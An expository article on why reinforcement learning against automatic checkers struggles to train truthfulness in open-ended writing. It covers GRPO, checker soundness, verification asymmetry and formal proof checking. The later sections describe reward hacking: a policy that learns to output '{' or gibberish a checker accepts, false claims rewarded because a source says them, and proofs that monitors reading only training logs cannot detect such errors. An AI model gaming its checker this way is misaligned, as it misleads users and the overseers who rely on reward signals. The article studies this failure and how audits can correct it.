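# Limits of verifier-based training for truthfulness in open-ended AI outputs

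## How training against an automatic checker works, and what truth would require of it

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a computer program rather than a person decides which of a language model's answers earn a reward during training. The program, called a verifier or checker, typically compares the model's final answer with a known solution or runs the model's code against a set of tests. Developers apply RLVR to models that already write fluently, and it has made models much better at mathematics and programming.

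Most of what people ask language models for, such as summaries, biographies, reports and advice, has no single known answer, unlike a sum. In *What is RLVR?*, the opening of a reference book on training against automatic checkers, Kyars says that the more verifiable a task is, the more training can improve it, and calls writing "extremely unverifiable". Whether such training can still make models truthful in open-ended writing depends first on what it rewards.

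### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy. It has adjustable parameters θ and assigns a probability to each possible response *y* to a prompt *x*. In each round of training, software draws a prompt, samples several responses from the policy and passes each to the verifier, which returns 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). The software then adjusts θ to make the accepted responses more probable and the rejected ones less probable. It repeats this over a large set of prompts.

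Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, define the goal of the process as the highest possible average verdict. As a sum over prompts and responses, that average is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{x} P(x) \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)$$

Here $P(x)$ is the probability of drawing prompt *x*, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy answers it with *y*, and $R(x,y)$ is the verdict. Because $R$ is either 0 or 1, $J$ is the probability that the verifier accepts a response. Correctness enters the formula only through $R$.

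The most common recipe for raising J is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) describes as the workhorse of the field. GRPO scores each response against the other responses to the same prompt. If the group has G responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the score of response *i*, its advantage, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_j r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_j (r_j - \mu)^2}$$

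with the standard deviation σ as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) defines it.

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" and the checker looks for the digits 408 at the end of each response. Of eight sampled responses, two end in 408 and five end in wrong numbers such as 398. The last ends in "four hundred and eight", which is correct, but the checker rejects it because it isn't in digits. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, so μ = 0.25 and σ = √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43. Each accepted response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If six of the eight had passed, the figures would be +0.58 and −1.73, because the rarer verdict always gets the larger advantage in absolute value. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *RePO* (2025) points out this limitation for tasks that are too easy or too hard.

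To compute the update, the software divides the new probability of each token (a word or a piece of one) by its old probability, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage of the whole response. In the version described in *DAPO* (2025), GRPO removes the incentive to push the ratio outside a narrow band around 1, so that a single batch cannot change the policy much. GRPO also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference model, though many implementations omit this penalty.

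Every token in a response receives the same advantage, which matters a good deal for truthfulness. Suppose one of the two accepted responses reads "17 × 20 = 350, 17 × 4 = 58, total 408". Both products are wrong (they should be 340 and 68), but the errors cancel. The checker returns 1 because the total is correct, and the update makes the two false statements more likely along with the correct total.

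### Two ways for a checker to be wrong

The response with the cancelling mistakes is an accepted error, or false positive, if the working was supposed to be right as well as the total. The response that spelled the number out in words is a rejected truth, or false negative. Both terms require a notion of correctness that is separate from the checker's verdict. Moya and colleagues write it as $c(x,y)$, which equals 1 when the response does what the task intended.

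A sound checker accepts nothing false: whenever R = 1, c = 1. A complete checker rejects nothing true: whenever c = 1, R = 1. Only when a checker is both do R and c coincide, and only then is J the probability of a correct response. Otherwise

$$J = P(\text{correct}) + P(\text{accepted error}) - P(\text{rejected truth})$$

If a model answers correctly 60% of the time, and the checker accepts errors making up 15% of all responses and rejects correct answers making up 5%, the average reward is 70%. The reward can rise to 75% because the model gets more questions right, writes numbers in the format the checker expects, or produces more of the errors that the checker accepts. Training rewards all three equally. To isolate the effect of accepted errors, Moya and colleagues assume a checker that accepts every correct answer, and show that under some conditions accepted errors increase as the reward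 rises.

Someone reading a response that has passed needs a different number, the share of accepted responses that are wrong. In the example, the checker accepts 55 correct responses and 15 wrong ones in every hundred, so 15/70, or about 21%, of accepted responses are wrong. A sound checker would reduce that share to zero. A complete checker that still let the same errors through would accept all 60 correct responses along with the 15 wrong ones, lowering the share only slightly, to 15/75, or 20%. Incompleteness also harms training by teaching the model to avoid some true answers.

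Ordinary verifiers fall short on both counts. Code can pass every test and still fail on inputs the tests don't cover. A string-matching program will reject correct answers in an unexpected form, as it did with the number written in words.

### The standard at its strictest

Proof checkers come closest to soundness. Lean, the one mathematicians now use most, is a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from the definitions and axioms. The result doesn't depend on how persuasive the proof looks or whether a person or a machine wrote it.

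Even a formal proof checker such as Lean can have bugs that make it accept false proofs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar, a specialist in formal verification, released an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, is false. Kumar then found that the same method made Lean accept a plain contradiction. According to IT之家's *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026), Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, had skipped a necessary check, and the developers released a fix the day they received the bug report. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that versions of the kernel now exist in several programming languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to turn up in another.

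Lean cannot confirm every true statement. It cannot check a correct argument that nobody has translated into its language, and by Gödel's incompleteness theorem some true statements of arithmetic have no proof from its axioms. In October 2026, OpenAI released 719 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model. About 42% of the main results had a Lean formalization, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI soon withdrew three further manuscripts over a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) notes that these came from a group without Lean proofs. The withdrawals count in the checker's favor, but they are not evidence that the other unformalized results are wrong.

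When a paper is described as "checked in Lean", the check may cover only some of its claims, and readers have to find out which. OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication is an example. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers by the schoolbook method takes about n³ operations, and for decades mathematicians looked for the smallest exponent that could replace the 3. In October 2026 OpenAI gave a method whose exponent comes arbitrarily close to 9/4, and in November it proved that no method can go below that. The exponent has a Lean proof. The November paper also states that, for each particular matrix size n, at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications and divisions are needed, but this bound has no Lean proof, according to Kasanmascheff in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. Kasanmascheff reports that the formal result holds even for methods that use division,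 while *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), a Russian report from the day after the release, limits it to methods without division.

Someone also has to read the formal statement itself, because Lean can establish that a statement has a proof but "not whether it is the intended statement" (*Validating a Lean Proof*, The Lean Language Reference). The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that it is very easy to write a complicated formula, name it TheRiemannHypothesis and prove something that is not the Riemann hypothesis.

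When a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself appeared in November 2026, it ran to some 17 million lines of Lean, too many for any human to read through. The people who verified it put the statement of the hypothesis in a separate file that drew only on Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had already vetted the wording. Two independent tools then confirmed that the 17 million lines proved exactly that statement, according to the verifiers' announcement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints. Humans did only a tiny share of the work, but without it the tools would have confirmed the proof of a string of symbols, with no assurance that the string expressed the Riemann hypothesis.

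### Truth, support, truthfulness and honesty

For sums and formal proofs, passing the check is almost the same as being right. Ordinary prose can pass a check and still be wrong, so it helps to have separate terms for passing and being right.

Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that matrix multiplication needs fewer than n³ operations. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* incorrectly gives his first name as Wolfgang. A claim's truth depends only on how the world is, while its support depends on the evidence a checker happened to retrieve. A checker that retrieved only this article would find "Wolfgang" supported and "Volker" contradicted, so a journalist's single slip would lead it to accept an error and reject a truth.

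Truthfulness is a property of the speaker, here the policy, which is truthful if it avoids false statements. In this sense, a model that refused every question would be perfectly truthful but useless. A policy is honest if it says what it believes. A model that learned the wrong first name from its training text and repeats it is honest but not truthful. A model that knows the right name but writes "Wolfgang" because the checker's source does is neither, yet it gets the reward. Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs, but a rough stand-in for a belief is the answer a model gives consistently when nothing rewards a different one. The objective J has no term for honesty, since R depends only on the prompt and the response.

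A factual claim is true or false because of how the world is, whether or not anybody can check it. What Strassen ate for breakfast on the day he finished his paper is a factual matter, though probably no checker could verify it. An evaluative claim, such as that the 1969 paper is the most important in its field, depends on a standard as well as on facts. Fixing a standard, such as the number of citations, makes the claim factual, but the choice of standard is still open to argument. Even in Lean, formalizing a proof helps to confirm its logic, as Techno-Science observes, but does not establish that the result is new or that the question was important.

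### What a pass tells the reader

Developers could use the same loop and the same formula for J to train a model on three outputs: the answer "408", a one-paragraph biography of Strassen, and a sentence of advice to a student. What can a reader conclude about each output if it passes the check?

For the multiplication problem, passing the check shows that the answer is right. The checker doesn't check the working, but a reader who wants only the answer doesn't need it to.

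The biography has no reference answer. Many different paragraphs would be acceptable, and each contains several factual claims, such as that Strassen is German, that he was born in 1936, and that he and Robert Solovay devised a fast test for prime numbers. A checker has to pick out the claims and look for evidence on each, so a pass means that the sources it retrieved agree with the claims it picked out. The sources may be wrong, as with "Wolfgang", and the paragraph may mislead by what it omits. The more claims a paragraph makes, the more likely it is to contain an error. If it makes ten claims and each has an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. Correctness is still well defined here, because each factual claim is either true or false, however hard it is to find out which.

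It is not clear that even this much holds for the advice "You should learn Lean before you start your doctorate." Part of it is factual, such as how long Lean takes to learn and whether the student's future supervisor will expect it. Part is a forecast about one person's career. The rest depends on what the student wants from a doctorate and what is worth giving up for it, and two well-informed advisers could disagree about that without either having a fact wrong. Nobody can say what $c(x,y)$ is for this sentence until somebody has chosen a standard. A developer can still install a verifier, usually a second language model that grades the response against written criteria, and training will push J up exactly as it did for the sum. A pass then means that the second model judged the sentence to meet the criteria, which leaves open whether they were the right criteria for this decision.

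## When checking a claim is easier than making it, and when it is not

The checker grades every response sampled in training, so using it is practical only if checking a response takes much less work than writing a good one. This is clearly true for sums with a known answer, and some people expect it to be true for prose too. In *LLM verification*, Cunningham (2025) predicts that documents will come with a checklist of properties that language models have verified, much as proofs now come with Lean checks and code with tests. The first item on the list is that the factual claims are accurate.

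### Where the assumption comes from

Factoring is the textbook example of a problem whose answer is easier to check than to find. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes and shares only the product, recovering the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second (Cook, 2024, *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*).

Computer scientists describe such cases with two classes of yes-or-no problem. P contains the problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input. NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, extra information that lets a checker confirm the "yes" in polynomial time. For example, a filled-in grid is a certificate that a Sudoku puzzle has a solution. Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checker can solve the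 problem itself and ignore the certificate.

The P versus NP question, as Knodel (2026) describes it in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, is whether finding solutions to certain problems is significantly harder than checking them. Most computer scientists think it is, but the question remains open. In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic separately proved VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for polynomials and arithmetic, which does not settle the original question, as Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains. It is also unknown how large the gap between finding and checking is. OpenAI has announced that one of its models disproved a hypothesis, used in hundreds of papers, about how slow the search for solutions has to be, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*.

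The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, applied the idea to training in July 2025. Wei's law holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Verifiability here means having five properties:

1. Everyone agrees what good solutions are (Wei's heading for this is "objective truth").
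2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The verdict tracks the quality of the solution closely, with little noise.
5. The check can rank solutions by quality instead of only passing or failing them.

The problem of finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 unit hexagons has all five. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes and tests candidate solutions, has done well on problems of this kind.

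Wei supports the law by noting that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But Wei also remarks that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so this evidence includes few tasks that could have counted against the law. Agreement also doesn't guarantee truth, since everyone can agree on a mistake. Only the low-noise property makes the verdict depend on whether a solution is right, and measuring the noise requires another way of knowing which solutions are right.

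Wei thinks checking an answer sometimes takes as much work as producing it, or more. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can quickly propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years. Monperrus describes a similar imbalance in academic publishing, where AI can now generate a paper in minutes but each submission takes reviewers hours.

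### Programs that halt

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that the intuition from P and NP only covers problems whose solutions are easy to check, because NP is defined as a class of such problems. His counterexample is writing a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. Writing one is trivial, since a program that prints "hello" will do, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts.

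Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that people who delegate work don't have to judge every possible program, because they can reject one they don't understand and ask for a plainer one. Christiano compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A pile of 6.000001 inches is very hard to measure, but the customer can ask for a taller one.

In a training loop, sending back hard cases means rejecting every response that the checker can't confirm. This keeps the checker sound but makes it incomplete, because it also rejects some correct responses. That doesn't matter when the task is to write a program that halts, since a plain program works as well as an obscure one. It matters more when someone asks why a war began, because the true answer may have no plainer version that a checker could confirm.

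Wentworth answered that verification gets hard when an adversary is looking for inputs that fool the checker, because the checker then has to be right about every input. On this view, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss errors. Wentworth expected that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing an error carried a death sentence. Christiano countered that nobody would be competent to write papers under that penalty either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful probability of catching bad work. This is partly true of training as well. A checker that catches a given kind of false statement three times in ten still lowers the average reward for making it, but does nothing to discourage a kind it always misses.

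Christiano also distinguished finding a flaw from confirming one. It is extremely hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, but usually easy to confirm a correct claim that it has one. If the argument is hard to follow, the person making it can demonstrate the hole by breaking into the system. Christiano looked at entries to a contest for "underhanded" C code, in which programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking programs, and thought that laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Wentworth objected that flaws too subtle to confirm would mostly go unnoticed, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano proposed looking for intermediate cases, such as flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm. Proposals to have one AI model criticize another's answers rely on flaws being easy to confirm.

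Another participant pointed out that the owner of a program could still keep asking for flaws, confirming them and fixing them without ever getting good grounds to believe that the program does exactly what it should. One confirmed flaw refutes the claim that a program has no flaws, but a search that finds nothing only makes that claim more likely. Suppose half of all programs have a flaw and a search finds an existing flaw 70% of the time. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that the program has a flaw is still 0.15/0.65, or about 23%. A checker for truthfulness faces the same difficulty because it has to confirm that a response contains no false claim.

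### What a certificate changes

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different tasks. Making something with a certain property, recognizing that property in something another person made, and checking evidence that comes with it can differ enormously in difficulty. Semiprimes, numbers that are the product of exactly two primes, are an example.

It is easy to make a semiprime by multiplying two primes, such as 89 × 97 = 8,633, but harder to recognize one. A quick test can show that 8,633 is not prime, but to learn that it has exactly two prime factors, a checker in practice has to find them. No published method could do this for the product of two 1,000-digit primes. If the maker also supplies the factors, the checker can easily multiply them and confirm that each is prime. The Solovay–Strassen primality test is fast enough for this even at 1,000 digits.

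Producing this certificate takes the maker no extra work, because whoever multiplied the primes already has them. A program that halts also has a certificate, the number of steps it takes, but the checker has to run the program for that many steps, which could take longer than anyone can wait. No general scheme of certificates can exist for programs that never halt. If one did, an algorithm could decide whether any program halts by trying possible certificates of halting and of not halting until one checked out, and Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this.

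A good certificate can let people trust a result without reading the work. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. Mathematicians found the 166-page manuscript very hard to learn from, and one told reporters that it was "not written for humans", according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). But OpenAI had also verified the proof in Lean, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* reports, so people can be confident in the result before anyone has digested the manuscript.

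### Many right answers

If a question has only one right answer, anyone who can produce that answer can check someone else's by comparing the two. Checking an answer is then about as easy as producing one, or easier. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* and show that it fails when a question has many right answers, because a response can then differ from the checker's own answer and still be right.

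Producing a right answer gets easier as the fraction of possible responses that are right grows. If that fraction is *f*, someone drawing responses at random needs 1/*f* draws on average to get a right one. That is a thousand draws if one response in a thousand is right, but only four if one in four is. The larger fraction doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular response is right. Chandak and colleagues compare this to darts, where a bigger board is easier to hit but its exact edge can be hard to define. Checking can still be easy when there are many right answers. For example, there are infinitely many odd numbers, and the last digit is enough to recognize one.

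One of Wei's examples, "Name a Dutch soccer player", has thousands of correct answers. A list of famous players speeds up checking, but when a response names a second-division goalkeeper who isn't on it, the checker must either look up the goalkeeper or reject a correct answer.

Chandak and colleagues also measured how much a reference answer helps a model judge. They compared verdicts on hard mathematics problems with the true grades, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. DeepSeek v3, a model with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 unaided and 0.98 when it only had to compare answers with the reference. A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the reference. When strong judges worked unaided on science and general-knowledge questions, more than 80% of their mistakes were accepting wrong answers. The researchers discarded questions that were too vague to answer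 without their multiple-choice options, which cut the data by more than half. The comparisons cover only questions with a single right answer, and a biography or a report has no reference answer to give the judge.

### What the measurements found

Mathematical proofs written in ordinary prose are open-ended, but experts can grade them strictly. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions to recent Olympiad-level problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Expert annotators graded all 1,860 steps, marking a step wrong if it contained a mistake, relied on an earlier mistake or lacked sufficient justification. They marked 58% of the steps correct. The grading took more than 500 hours, or over two and a half hours per solution, while Gemini took at most 15 minutes to write one.

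Pandit and colleagues then had 29 models grade the same steps. One measure was balanced accuracy, the average of a verifier's accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on wrong ones, so random guessing gets 50%. GPT-5 did best with 86.5%, while Llama-3.3-70B got 54.3%. Llama's score and the published harmonic mean of its two accuracies imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 10% of the wrong ones. The weaker verifiers generally failed this way, accepting nearly everything. Models that were better at solving hard problems tended to rank higher as verifiers, which suggests that checking proofs like these takes some of the skill that writing them does.

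When GPT-5, Gemini and Claude graded their own solutions, the share of steps they graded correctly was consistently higher than the share they had solved correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that verifying tends to be easier than solving, but the comparison sets a low bar. A verifier that accepts every step agrees with the annotators on exactly the steps that are correct. If 58% of a solution's steps are correct, this verifier scores 58%, the same as the solve rate, without checking anything. To beat its own solve rate, a model only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones.

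Checking has a clearer advantage in web research. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) counted how many search-tool calls three open models made to find an answer and how many they made to check a proposed one.

| Model | BrowseComp (find / check) | BrowseComp-zh (find / check) | GAIA (find / check) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 75.3 / 18.0 | 48.3 / 9.0 | 17.4 / 10.6 |
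| K2 | 27.8 / 11.2 | 38.2 / 6.3 | 6.2 / 5.8 |
| Qwen3-2507 | 32.4 / 11.3 | 18.8 / 9.7 | 9.7 / 7.9 |

The checks also improved the results. On 100 BrowseComp questions, GLM-4.5 reached 35.7% accuracy by majority vote over eight attempts. Using 32 attempts raised accuracy to 40.8% but took about 560 more tool calls. Having the model check the original eight attempts instead, and weighting the votes accordingly, raised accuracy to 45% with only about 100 more calls. At least one of the 32 attempts was right on 67% of the questions, so majority voting often failed to select a correct answer that the model had produced.

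Answers to BrowseComp questions are unusually easy to check. Chandak and colleagues note that the question writers were told to give each question a single, indisputable short answer. One question asks for a video game from 1992 and lists facts about the other games in its series, which a checker can look up. A request for a report on the history of video games includes no such list.

A third kind of measurement concerns what models can confirm from memory. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) define the generation-verification gap as the difference between how well a model verifies and how well it generates. They distinguish the factual gap, between recognizing a fact and recalling it, from the computational gap of P and NP and the aesthetic gap, as when readers recognize great prose they couldn't write. To study the factual gap, they trained eight open models on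 invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to confirm the facts before they could state them, and they retained the ability to confirm them better when training moved on to unrelated material. When the models were then taught a different answer, they began to state the new one but continued to accept the old one too.

The gap also shows up with real facts. When Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it gave the right score 50% of the time. When shown a score, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If it checked 100 answers, half of them right, it would accept 40 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so 13% of the answers it accepted would be wrong. That share would be higher if a model's own errors are more convincing than the altered scores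 in the test, which they may well be. Longer reasoning didn't meaningfully improve the model's overall accuracy as a checker. Models could neither recall nor recognize facts about events with little coverage on the web, so a checker that relies on memory is least useful where a model is most likely to make something up.

### Which factual claims have certificates

Cunningham's checklist has a single tick for the accuracy of all factual claims in a document. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, likewise puts factual questions into one class, calling them "ideally verifiable" because more information could in principle settle them, unlike open-ended advice, which depends partly on standards that people don't share. But factual claims differ greatly in what information would settle them and whether anybody could get it.

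The easiest claims to check are about dated events, such as the claim that Anthropic released its papers on lattice cryptography on November 30, 2026. The certificate is a record from the time, which exists for most public events. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) gives that date. Such a record is a weaker certificate than a pair of prime factors, because an article can be wrong, as one was about Strassen's first name. The claim also has to include the date. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were worse at rejecting the wrong song for a chart position if that song had held the position a week earlier or later.

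Universal and negative claims are much easier to refute than to confirm. Writing about the AI proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, VP ≠ VNP and the Navier–Stokes result, Tom's Hardware states that "none of these proofs have actually been verified". One counterexample is enough to refute this, and Root.cz had already reported that Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP had passed a check by three independently written programs. If "verified" means a full review by human mathematicians, that report is not a counterexample, so a checker must first decide what the word means. A checker could confirm a claim about three proofs by going through each one. When there are too many cases to list, confirmation requires a general argument, which is seldom available outside mathematics. A single example can easily be mistaken for such an argument. In one solution in Hard2Verify, Gemini stated a general result after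 proving it for only one input, and the verifier Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step.

The claim "Nobody knows a fast way to factor large numbers" is even harder to check, because no search can cover everything that people know. In late November 2026 there were unconfirmed rumors that an AI company had found such a method. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that on December 3 an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said there had been a new and valid discovery affecting encryption algorithms in use, but would not name the algorithms. The agency had learned of it through classified channels, which a checker that searches the web could not have seen. "Nobody has published a fast way to factor large numbers" is a safer claim, though its only support is a search that found nothing.

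Claiming that a list is complete means claiming that nothing left off it belongs there. This can be checked directly when some authority decides what belongs on the list. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize Problems, so a checker can compare an answer with the institute's list to see whether it names them all. There is no such authoritative list of the causes of the First World War, so confirming each cause in an answer doesn't show whether the answer omits others.

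The best evidence for a causal claim such as "this diet lowers blood pressure" is a large randomized trial. Trials exist for many medical treatments but for few of the other things people ask about. A checker can quickly confirm that a trial exists and what it reported, but not that the researchers ran it properly. For claims about what caused a single event, there is no such trial to check. Tom's Hardware, for example, says a combination of rumors, social media posts and news reports led people to believe that most encryption was about to break. A checker can confirm that the posts came first, but nobody can rerun that week without them to see whether people would still have believed it.

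A forecast can't be checked against its outcome when a model makes it. Wei, for example, expects AI to solve any solvable problem with all five properties "in the next few years". If this forecast came with a list of problems and a deadline, it could be checked once the deadline had passed. Until then, a checker can examine only the facts behind the forecast and the forecaster's past record. Developers can't wait years for an outcome during a training run, but they can use questions that were settled after the model's training data ended. Even so, a single outcome is weak evidence about whether a forecast was good, because an event with a true probability of 80% fails to happen one time in five.

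## What training does with the errors a checker accepts

Developers usually choose a checker by testing it on a fixed set of responses they already know are right or wrong. During training, each update makes accepted responses more common, including those the checker accepts by mistake, so an error rate measured beforehand can be a poor guide to the error rate a few hundred updates later.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) saw this happen in mathematics, in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. Their checker first compared the final answer with a reference using hand-written rules, then used a small language model to recheck the answers the rules had rejected. They tried an off-the-shelf model and a version of it that they had fine-tuned for checking. On the test set, fine-tuning raised recall, the share of correct answers the checker accepted, from 0.49 to 0.62, and precision, the share of accepted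 answers that were correct, from 0.68 to 0.73.

The fine-tuned checker did worse as a training target. After about 450 rounds, the reward it gave surged, while GPT-4o judged fewer and fewer of the policy's sampled answers correct. The policy had learned to output a single character such as "{", or long stretches of gibberish, and the checker accepted both. At its best, this policy averaged 55.6% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for the policy trained with the off-the-shelf model and 55.0% for the one trained with the rules alone.

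A checker that accepts "{" as correct can still score well on an ordinary test set, because hardly any responses there consist of "{" alone. During training, the policy can exploit even a single error like this once it finds it.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya and colleagues work out when training goes wrong this way. Let $p_G$ be the probability of a correct response and $p_H$ the probability of an accepted error, which they call a hack. Their checker accepts every correct response, so the average reward is $p = p_G + p_H$, and the share of accepted responses that are wrong is $q = p_H/p$.

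In an invented example, 30% of a model's responses before training are correct and 5% are errors that the checker accepts. After training, 20% are correct and 50% are accepted errors. The share of correct responses has fallen by a third, and errors have risen from 14% to 71% of accepted responses, even though the reward has doubled from 0.35 to 0.70.

Since $p_G = p(1-q)$, correctness changes at the rate

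$$\frac{dp_G}{dt} = (1-q)\frac{dp}{dt} - p\frac{dq}{dt}$$

The term with $dp/dt$ is the correctness gained because the checker accepts more responses. The term with $dq/dt$ is the correctness lost because errors make up more of what it accepts. Correctness falls whenever the loss is larger:

$$p\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\frac{dp}{dt}$$

In the invented example, if we average the start and end values of $p$ and $q$, the rise in acceptance adds 0.571 × 0.35, or 20 percentage points. The shift toward errors subtracts 0.525 × 0.571, or 30 points, for a net loss of 10 points.

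Moya and colleagues prove that a later moment in training has higher reward but lower correctness than an earlier one if and only if this inequality holds at some point between some such pair of moments. The proof treats training as gradient flow, an idealization in which the parameters move continuously in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. Under gradient flow, the average reward never falls, even when the model is getting worse.

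### What makes accepted errors spread

Training generally changes the ratio of correct responses to accepted errors, even though both earn the same reward. All responses depend on the same parameters, so making one kind more likely changes the probability of the others.

For each group of responses, let $\bar{s}$ be the gradient of the logarithm of the group's probability, which points in the direction that makes the group more likely fastest. With G for correct responses, H for accepted errors and N for rejected responses, the log odds of an accepted response being wrong, $\log(p_H/p_G)$, change at the rate

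$$p(1-p)\Big[\underbrace{(\bar{s}_H-\bar{s}_G)\cdot(\bar{s}_G-\bar{s}_N)}_{\text{correctness-to-hack leakage}} + \underbrace{q\,\lVert\bar{s}_H-\bar{s}_G\rVert^2}_{\text{hack bias}}\Big]$$

The share of errors grows exactly when the bracket is positive.

Leakage is positive when the change that favors correct responses over rejected ones also favors accepted errors over correct responses. Suppose a checker of biographies rejects vague paragraphs and accepts specific ones. Training a model to replace vague statements with correct dates and places might increase confidently invented details even more than correct ones, because inventing a date is easier than recalling the right one.

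Hack bias comes from the errors the checker already accepts. Each update pushes the model toward these errors in proportion to their share of accepted responses. This bias is never negative, and it can reinforce itself by increasing that share.

Leakage can also be negative and outweigh hack bias. In the simplest case, there is one prompt with one possible response of each kind, and each response has its own adjustable parameter. Leakage is then −1 and the squared distance is 2, so the share of errors grows only if errors are already more common than correct responses. Training that started from the 14% share in the invented example would have eliminated the errors. For errors to become dominant from such a low share, learning to be correct has to make them more likely as a side effect, or at least suppress them much less than it does here.

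Moya and colleagues simulated this with small policies that choose from fixed lists of responses. The checker initially accepted two thirds of the responses. When half of the accepted responses were initially wrong, correctness fell from the start. When 30% were wrong, it rose and later fell, and when 10% were wrong, it kept rising. They then kept the initial share of wrong responses among those accepted at 30% and changed only the features of the rejected responses. Depending on those features, correctness fell early, fell late or kept rising, so even a perfect measurement of the initial error rate would not have predicted the result.

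### What the training record can't reveal

A developer may not be able to catch the problem from the training logs. Moya and colleagues prove three limits on what anyone can do with a log that contains every prompt, response and verdict, as well as the model's parameters and gradients, but no other information about correctness.

No monitor can detect accepted errors from the training log alone. The same checker could give identical verdicts in two cases, one where everything it accepts is correct and one where some of it is wrong. Because training uses only the verdicts, the logs would also be identical, and a monitor that reads only the log would raise an alarm equally often in both cases.

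Knowing that a checker has accepted some errors doesn't help to identify them. For any monitor and any accepted response, some assignment of right and wrong to the responses is consistent with every verdict in the log and makes the monitor's label for that response wrong at least half the time.

No adjustment based only on the log can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses. The same log could come from two situations in which the correct and incorrect accepted responses are swapped, so an update that removes errors in one would remove correct responses in the other. This limit also applies to regularization, such as a penalty for drifting from the original model.

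These are limits on guarantees, and outside knowledge can get around them. Anyone who reads the response "{" knows that it doesn't solve a mathematics problem. A plausible but invented date of birth is harder to catch, because reading the response doesn't expose it.

The analysis also assumes that the checker and the mix of prompts stay the same throughout training. The three limits would remain without the assumption that the checker accepts every correct response, since dropping it only adds to the possible worlds consistent with the log. Training could then also lower correctness by eliminating correct responses that the checker rejects.

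### What audits add

An audit takes more resources than the checker, but it establishes whether an accepted response is correct. Each audit adds information that the log can't provide, because it rules out every possible world inconsistent with its result.

Moya and colleagues use audits to correct the training update. They compute the direction that would make the audited errors more likely, remove the part of it that would change the reward, and subtract the rest from the update. To a first approximation, the reward grows as it would without the correction, so any probability the errors lose goes to correct responses. They prove that accepted errors become less likely and correct responses more likely if the audits cover all the errors the model makes and the correction is strong enough to outweigh the reward's effect on those errors.

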